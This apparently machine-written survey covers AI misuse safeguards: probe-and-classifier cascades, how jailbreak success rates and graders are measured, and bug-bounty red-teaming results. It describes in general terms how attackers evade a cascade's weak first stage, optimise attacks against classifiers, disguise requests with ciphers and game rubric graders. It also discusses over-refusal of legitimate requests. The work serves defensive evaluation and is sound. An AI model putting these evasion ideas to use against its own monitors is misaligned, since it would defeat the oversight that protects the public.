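In a cascade, every exchange goes through the first stage, and only the suspicious ones go on to the second. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cost of each stage per exchange and $e$ the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost is then

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Since harmful exchanges are a tiny part of real traffic, $e$ is nearly the same as the first stage's false positive rate.

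Before turning to probes, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two language models. The second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage used about a third as much compute and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of $0.33 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.43$ units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the researchers' figure. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save at most another 23%, so larger savings required a first stage that used much less compute.

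The formula is only approximate. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, the single model that reads prompt and answer together. The newer second-stage model alone used three times less, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8, whereas the formula gives 2.3. Rounded inputs may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the formula assumes every exchange takes the same compute, when a long suspicious conversation takes more to reread than a short one.

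A cascade also has a weakness that the cost formula does not capture. If the second stage sees only what the first stage escalates, the recall of the whole system is the product

$$r = r_1 \times r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and $r_2$ the share of those that the second stage catches. Stages with 95% and 90% give 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 95%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. A false alarm at that point costs some computation and a short delay, whereas a false alarm at the end costs a refusal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of their stored red-teaming attempts.

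### Early evidence that probes can do the screening

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a low-compute first stage would miss too much. They used about 70,000 synthetic examples to train detectors to recognise prompts about biological weapons, and applied the detectors to a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The study covered only prompts, which make up most of the text a model processes.

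Their probes differed in how they reduced a whole prompt to one score. One averaged the activations over all tokens. Another scored every token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. The third added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the final token. The researchers also tried retraining a copy of only the protected model's last layer as a classifier, while the model kept using the original.

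The researchers compared the probes and the retrained layer with ordinary classifiers of several sizes, at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The moving-average and added-question probes did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the protected model. The plain-average probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which uses 0.6%. The single retrained layer slightly outperformed a classifier that uses 25%. The researchers gave only illustrative compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer (0.1% for the moving-average probe and 4.25% for the layer), because the real figures depend on confidential details of the model. The ranking by compute is still clear, since one layer is a small part of a large model and a linear probe is far smaller than a layer.

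Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. At some thresholds, the cascade was even slightly more accurate than its second stage alone. This can happen when the two stages make different mistakes. A first stage with a low threshold passes nearly all attacks to the second stage but clears many harmless prompts that the second stage would have wrongly flagged.

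None of the attacks in this study targeted the detectors under test, because the red-teamers were attacking other models and classifiers and did not know these probes existed. An attacker who knows about a cascade only has to find inputs that the weak first stage classifies as safe, because those inputs never reach the strong second stage. A probe may also be easier to fool than a separate classifier, since it depends on the internal state of the model that the attacker is manipulating. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore called for tests in which people attack the detectors directly before anyone accepts the results as they stand.

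### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for production puts a linear probe in front of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe reads every exchange during generation. When its score crosses a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

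The probe's score therefore still carries slightly more than half the weight after the probe escalates an exchange. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested keeping the first score, as an improvement on cascades that discard it.

The researchers measured the system in a shadow deployment, in which the detectors score live traffic without acting on the result. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. For the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day, this would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals a day, or fewer than one refusal per hundred escalations. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system caught, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

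The costs below are relative to the pair of separate input and output classifiers:

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving follows from the cost formula. Because the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates only 5.5% of traffic, the cascade needs about an eighteenth of the compute it would take to run the second stage on everything. The rest of the saving comes from a second-stage model that uses less compute. If the original pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for the first system,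 the production system would add less than 1%. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but less than the pair.

Red-teamers have tried to defeat this system, unlike the detectors in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' study. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, they found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than in any of the three earlier designs. They tested the whole system, so the results don't show how well the probe alone would resist attacks.

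### Why two different detectors help each other

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that combining a probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone. They also tested combining two external classifiers, but the gain was modest. That pair stopped fewer attacks than the probe and classifier together and took more compute to run.

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If two detectors have errors of the same size, with variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

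$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two scores removes only 5% of the variance if their correlation is 0.9, and 25% if it is 0.5. On the red-teamers' attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. A plausible reason is that the external classifiers are both language models reading the same text, so a disguise that confuses one is likely to confuse the other. The probe instead reads the internal state of the protected model, which has to understand a disguised request to answer it.

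This explanation fits the results, but the correlations do not prove it. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, the choice hardly mattered, since equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

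*Constitutional Classifiers++* compared probes with external classifiers on exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens. Real prompts can be far longer, for instance when a programmer pastes in a whole codebase. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this difference in length can ruin a probe's performance. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

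They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly longer than 900,000 tokens, in which a short request sat before, after or between pieces of ordinary code. A probe that averages over the whole prompt fails here because the ordinary code dilutes the harmful tokens' scores. If 300 harmful tokens score +10 and the other 899,700 score −1, the average is −0.996, almost the same as for harmless code. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but a million tokens give many more chances for a stray high score than a thousand do.

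The design they selected is a compromise. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer a linear probe. The network's output gives each token a harm score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ for how much that token should count. The probe averages the scores within a window of ten tokens and takes the highest average in the prompt:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

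A short harmful passage can fill a window no matter how long the rest of the prompt is, but a single odd token usually can't. The table compares this design with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. The last column covers short attacks that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
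|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The moving average that worked well in Anthropic's 2025 study catches long attacks here, but it flags far too much harmless code. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it probably did well on rewritten attacks in large part because it flags almost anything related to security.

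Another solution is to train the probe directly on long prompts. This worked about as well overall as the best designs trained on short prompts, but training took 22 times the computing resources because the activations for the whole set of long prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. The team also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that did about as well as the selected one and also relies on the highest scores in a prompt.

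Kramár and colleagues rank detectors by a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe has an error of 2.64%, while Flash has an error of 2.04% but costs more than 10,000 times as much. The weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it lets a probe have a low error while missing more than 40% of the rewritten attacks.

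Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It clears prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that would mean escalating about 2% of prompts, if those prompts were of average length. The margins of error overlap for most of these settings, so the cascade's low cost is a stronger reason to use it than any gain in accuracy.

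The work informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in its Gemini products. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They also studied only prompts, while Anthropic's probe monitors the answer as well.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, describes a cascade whose first tier checks only whether a message is about a sensitive subject, either biology and chemistry or cyber security. If it is, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, assigns the answer to a category in a written classification of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

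A topic filter is harder to evade than a filter for harm. If every question about pathogens goes to the second tier, an attacker has to hide the subject itself, not just make the question look innocent. But a topic filter also escalates more traffic, because it has to flag every exchange on the subject or it will miss cases. If 5% of the exchanges on a programming service concern security, the second tier has to review at least that 5%, even if all of them are harmless. Anthropic's probe screens for harm from the start and can clear most ordinary science questions with little compute, but it has to classify more than the subject correctly.

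For Astra, the first tier combines classifiers that read the model's activations with an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them triggers escalation. This raises recall, since an attack has to get past all of them, but it also produces more false alarms. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI retrains and retunes the activation classifiers for each model.

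The company introduced a second use of activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 models earlier in 2026 and reserves it for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the stream to the user until a separate check of the content determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. A false alarm therefore causes a pause instead of a refusal, so the classifier's threshold can be lower.

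OpenAI tests the monitor on hard examples, which include borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic cases of conduct it has not yet seen. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor for Astra performs about as well on these examples as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Recall on this test set is not an estimate of recall on real misuse, because real misuse may be easier to recognise or may include methods missing from the set.

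SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards as a whole. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's own refusals, its evasive answers and the monitor's blocks, so they don't measure the monitor's contribution separately. They do suggest that OpenAI achieved part of the higher recall by accepting more false positives.

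The same trade-off applies to OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Either a better detector or a lower threshold would produce such an increase. OpenAI described its approach as deliberately conservative and acknowledged that it interferes with harmless use. The company lets people whose prompts are blocked in ChatGPT or in Codex, its programming tool, retry them on a less capable model.

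## How the success of a jailbreak is measured

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful help the attacker sought. Researchers usually use it to measure how often a determined person would still get harmful help despite a safeguard, which the number of blocked exchanges does not show. The rate depends on four choices: the questions asked, the attacks tried, the number of attempts allowed, and the grader, which is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of models or attacks are unsound because researchers made these choices differently for the models or attacks they compared.

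### Questions and attempts

A successful jailbreak means little if the question was harmless. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 questions, each written to break AI companies' rules, and reported that models answered between 31% and 52% of the questions without a jailbreak. But Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found many that no reasonable reading of the rules would forbid. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged one to be a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven to be borderline and two to be harmless.

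The number of attempts can change the result even more. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A jailbreak's reported success rate can be the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A rate of this kind rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of this kind, 89%, for their own method, and 31% for a rival. For their own method, a program picked the most promising of 392 answers to each question, while the rival method got a single answer.

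The average success rate per attempt is not enough to predict how many questions repeated attempts will unlock. If every question has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts at each will unlock about 63% of them. If one question in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will still unlock only 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but more random settings gave more questions a small chance of success, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose.

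They also asked a small Llama 2 model each of Chu and colleagues' questions 50 times, without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on that model, with about 50 attempts per question. The graders differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak method should at least beat plain repetition. A real attacker may not get 50 attempts if the provider closes the account first.

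### The benchmarks of 2024

Three public benchmarks from 2024 each fixed part of this problem. Results from earlier studies were hard to compare because the studies used different attacks, questions and graders. *HarmBench* therefore tested 18 automated attack methods and 33 models with one standard procedure, using a classifier trained to grade the results.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) aims to make jailbreak experiments reproducible. Many researchers had withheld their attack prompts or tested commercial models that later changed, so nobody could repeat their experiments. JailbreakBench archives the prompts and answers and records how many queries each attack needed, which ranged from 25 to 12.8 million on one defended model. The benchmark also pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic.

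In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues set out to correct inflated success rates. When they tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that popular question sets contained near-duplicates and questions that nobody could answer. A person with internet access could answer any of their own 313 questions within an hour, so a grader can check whether a model's answer is any good.

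### Refusal matching and judge models

The simplest grader is refusal matching, in which a program searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. Nonsense therefore counts as a success, and so does a friendly answer to some other question. Chao and colleagues compared this method with five other graders on 300 pairs of prompts and answers, using the majority verdict of three experts as the reference:

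| Grader | Agreement with experts | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (moderation classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (moderation classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

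The error rates imply that about 110 of the 300 answers were real successes. A program that always answered "failed" would have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, more often than refusal matching did. Souly and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested refusal matching on 1,361 answers that people had rated from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). It overrated the answers by 0.48 on average and tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

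The last two graders in the table are judge models, general language models that read the question and the answer and give a verdict. Their agreement of about 90% is close to the experts' agreement with one another, about 95%. A moderation classifier can be a poor substitute because it checks for harmful language rather than whether an answer helps someone do harm. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can contain offensive language without helping anyone, while dangerous instructions can sound neutral. Judge models sometimes refuse to read the material, so Chao and colleagues had to write a special prompt for Llama 3 70B, and Mu used a model with its refusals removed.

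How closely a grader agrees with people depends on the test set as well as the grader. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's classifier as comparable to GPT-4 in its agreement with people. Chao and colleagues found that its agreement was 12 percentage points lower than GPT-4's, while Souly and colleagues found that it hardly overrated answers at all.

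### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the single verdict with separate criteria. In StrongREJECT, a judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content. This grader's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for refusal matching.

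A convincing answer can still be wrong, which matters most for weapons questions because few graders know the subject. Researchers can therefore grade answers against a rubric, built for each question from the answers of a model without safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the unprotected model's answer. If the unprotected model's answer meets 20 criteria, a jailbroken answer that meets 10 counts as harmful. The cut-off is a convention, since half of a procedure may be useless to one attacker but enough for another who can find the rest elsewhere.

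The research group FAR.AI combines such a rubric with two other tests. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from a DeepSeek model whose safeguards they had bypassed, then had the same model list the harmful content in them. An answer to a jailbreak attempt counts as a success only if it contains at least half of the listed elements and scores at least 0.75 out of 1 both for compliance and for relevance to the original request.

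The group's own red-teamers checked 600 graded attempts by hand. The combined grader matched their judgments on 89.0% and counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of successes. The red-teamers were not subject specialists, so they checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct.

Mu compared six graders on two other sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the six need a general model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from the method. JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both sets. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES's developers built the first set, but JADES also led on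 the second, which a rival grader's developers built. This suggests that JADES's success was not mainly due to being tested on its developers' own data.

JailbreakBench's judge prompt had done well in its developers' own test with a different model, but it had the lowest F1 score on the first set. On the second set it agreed with people on 85.5% of answers. Always answering "failed" would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes. The published rates imply that the judge counted about 85 successes, of which only about 55 were real. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, only because the 18 or so successes it missed partly offset the 30 or so failures it counted as successes.

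### How grader errors distort comparisons

Let $s$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the grader counts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts. On average the measured rate $m$ is

$$m = r\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show that two equally safe models can appear to differ. Suppose that half of the attacks on each model truly succeed, and that the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it counts 90% of true successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed such a difference in practice, as their graders often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Researchers should therefore report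 a grader's errors for each model and each type of attack, not only its overall accuracy.

With FAR.AI's error rates, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%. This matters for the leaderboard because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if its measured success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain. If the grader missed the same share of successes for every jailbreak, one that always worked would be measured at about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successes, it would be measured at about 67% and usually fail to qualify. The miss rate must vary somewhat between jailbreaks, since the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on one model, Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness in biology than in cyber security, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

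### Why a jailbroken model may give a worse answer

A jailbreak that overcomes every refusal may still yield poor answers, because a disguised request may require the model to decode the question, follow long instructions and disguise its answer while solving the actual problem.

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, apart from any effect on refusals. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful questions and gave the resulting prompts to a model without safety training. In the second, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in models with safety training tended to reduce the quality of answers the most.

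Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss a name and a formula. If $B$ is the accuracy of the original model and $J$ the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it does answer, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B-J}{B}$$

The Jailbreak Tax measures how accurately models answer questions after they have been jailbroken. This required questions with known answers, so the researchers trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology and then jailbroke them. They also reworded maths problems to mention dangerous things, which a commercial model refused without any added training or instructions. Because the rewording itself might have confused the model, they made a second version about harmless things such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy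 and others reduced it by up to 92%, even when they were equally good at overcoming refusals. An attack success rate based on refusals alone would not have shown this difference.

The two disguise attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. By this formula, their taxes were 56% and 34%. These percentages understate the damage, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

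Defenders cannot count on jailbreaks making newer models much less accurate. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, and tried ten ways of phrasing each task to find the best result an attacker could get. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. This seems to be mainly because stronger models decode disguised requests more reliably. For example, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

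The loss of capability also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial of an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average, so long technical projects may suffer more than single questions do. But the trend across models is clear enough that Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

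### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the safeguards respond and changes the attack accordingly. A static test tends to overstate robustness because a real attacker is free to look for the best attack, not just the best one on the list. If $\alpha(a)$ is the true success rate of attack $a$, $S$ is the list and $A$ is everything an attacker could try, then

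$$\max_{a \in S} \alpha(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \alpha(a)$$

The gap is likely to grow as a list ages, since developers can train against well-known attacks. Chao and colleagues made the same point about attacks carried over from undefended models, which give only a lower bound on the worst case, so they called for testing each defence with attacks tailored to it.

The FAR.AI leaderboard shows how much the choice of attacks matters even within a static test. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known techniques that can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had chosen, on 360 questions about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To limit the cost, they tested each combination on a small sample first and ran the full set only for those that did well. The tests took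 place in June and July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of combinations that worked as universal jailbreaks rose from 1.8% to 46%, with the same model and techniques. The red-teamer had not tailored the set to any particular model, so a tailored set would probably have done even better.

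The zeros show that two of the models resist common attacks much better than the other two, but some attacks may still work on them. When none of 1,000 randomly sampled combinations succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean some 300,000 working combinations in a space of 100 million. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because repeating an iterative search across so many combinations and questions would take too many resources. They therefore present their standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure.

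Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked most of their fixed jailbreaks nearly every time. But an attack optimised automatically against the classifier got past it on 92% to 100% of test questions and reduced the strongest model's accuracy by only about 2%.

A static test can also understate robustness if it leaves out part of the defence. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, criticise earlier studies for attacking models alone, when deployed services usually have filters too. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes an input filter, the answer passes an output filter and a judge finds the answer harmful. One attack succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to Mistral 7B without filters, but OpenAI's moderation filter detected all of the attack's prompts. Nearly every type of attack they tried could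 be detected by at least one filter.

That result is encouraging but probably too favourable to the filters. A provider has to choose a filter before knowing which attack it will face, and most of these attacks were designed to defeat a model's refusals, not the filters. Adaptive tests also have a drawback, because their results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. A fixed list is better for comparing models or checking that an update has not weakened a safeguard. Supporting a claim that a safeguard will withstand a determined attacker requires an adaptive test with a stated budget.

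### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also need to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. The clearest way to combine the two measures is to hold one fixed and compare systems on the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this by setting their detectors to the same refusal rate on WildChat. Without a fixed refusal rate, a developer could make any detector look more robust by lowering its threshold.

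Ordinary conversations rarely come close to a forbidden subject, so they reveal little about how the system treats a virologist or a security engineer. JailbreakBench tests this directly by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, so a safeguard that reacts to keywords will refuse both. Xin and colleagues used the same design on a larger scale, with 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless counterparts. Results on the harmless requests need careful interpretation too, since Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of those in JailbreakBench are borderline and that providers may disagree about whether to refuse them.

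Matched sets, like the 300 benign prompts in BELLS-O, are too small to measure the low refusal rates that a large service needs. If a system refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 417 requests, the limit is about 0.7%. To confirm a rate below 0.05%, the level of Anthropic's production system, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless requests with no refusals. A developer therefore needs a matched set to find out which users get false positives, and a large sample of real traffic to find out how many false positives there are.

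## Red-teaming campaigns and what their results can show

Red-teamers attack a developer's safeguards with its permission so that the developer can measure and repair the weaknesses. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report.

### How a bounty works

Sharma and colleagues ran the first of these bounties to test an early prototype of their classifiers. They used HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for experience, available time and ethical judgment. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

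The participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers picked questions that would not themselves spread dangerous information, and explained the design of the safeguards. Participants who thought an attack had worked submitted a report with the model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on a rubric as an average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants then learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and the programme paid $95,000 in total.

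Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned which answers met the standard, something a novice could not judge. They could also keep trying after the classifiers blocked them, whereas a provider may close a customer's account for this. The bounty therefore tested the model and its classifiers but not the later layers of defence.

To estimate the effort, the researchers divided the usage logs into short periods and counted those in which each participant was active. They then paid participants $50 to report their hours in a survey and used the answers to adjust the totals. They estimated about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies on participants' own reports.

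None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A developer could therefore make its safeguards look much better or worse by choosing different questions, so Sharma and colleagues recommend using those that a real attacker would need answered.

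Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that picked up rubric points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The rewards may also have caused the results to understate how strong an attack could be, because participants earned the money at half the detail and had little reason to look for a stronger one.

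The researchers later ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts through several versions of the model. Even the version without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Most queries in such a campaign would therefore have failed even against a model with no safeguards.

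### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the same approach to test four later systems, with eight questions and maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They define a high-risk vulnerability as a single attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Some systems were tested far more than others, so their main measure is the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They count queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which leaves out people who may have used the free access for something else.

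| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

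The intervals in the last column are arithmetic from the published counts and do not appear in the paper. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that the number found follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If testers found $k$ vulnerabilities in $n$ thousand queries, the exact limits $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_U$ are the rates that satisfy

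$$P(K \ge k \mid \lambda_L n) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le k \mid \lambda_U n) = 0.025$$

For the production system, $k$ is 1 and $n$ is 198. The upper limit $\lambda_U$ satisfies $e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.025$, where $m = 198\lambda_U$. Solving gives $m = 5.57$, so the upper limit is 0.028 per thousand queries, more than five times the measured rate. The lower limit is about 1/220 of the upper limit.

All four intervals overlap, so the ranking is less certain than the measured rates suggest. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the production system and the separate classifiers combined, and the production system received 22% of the queries. If the two were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding one or none of the 14 in the production system.

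There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on separate classifiers. The three newer systems had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data provide very little evidence about how the three newer systems compare with one another.

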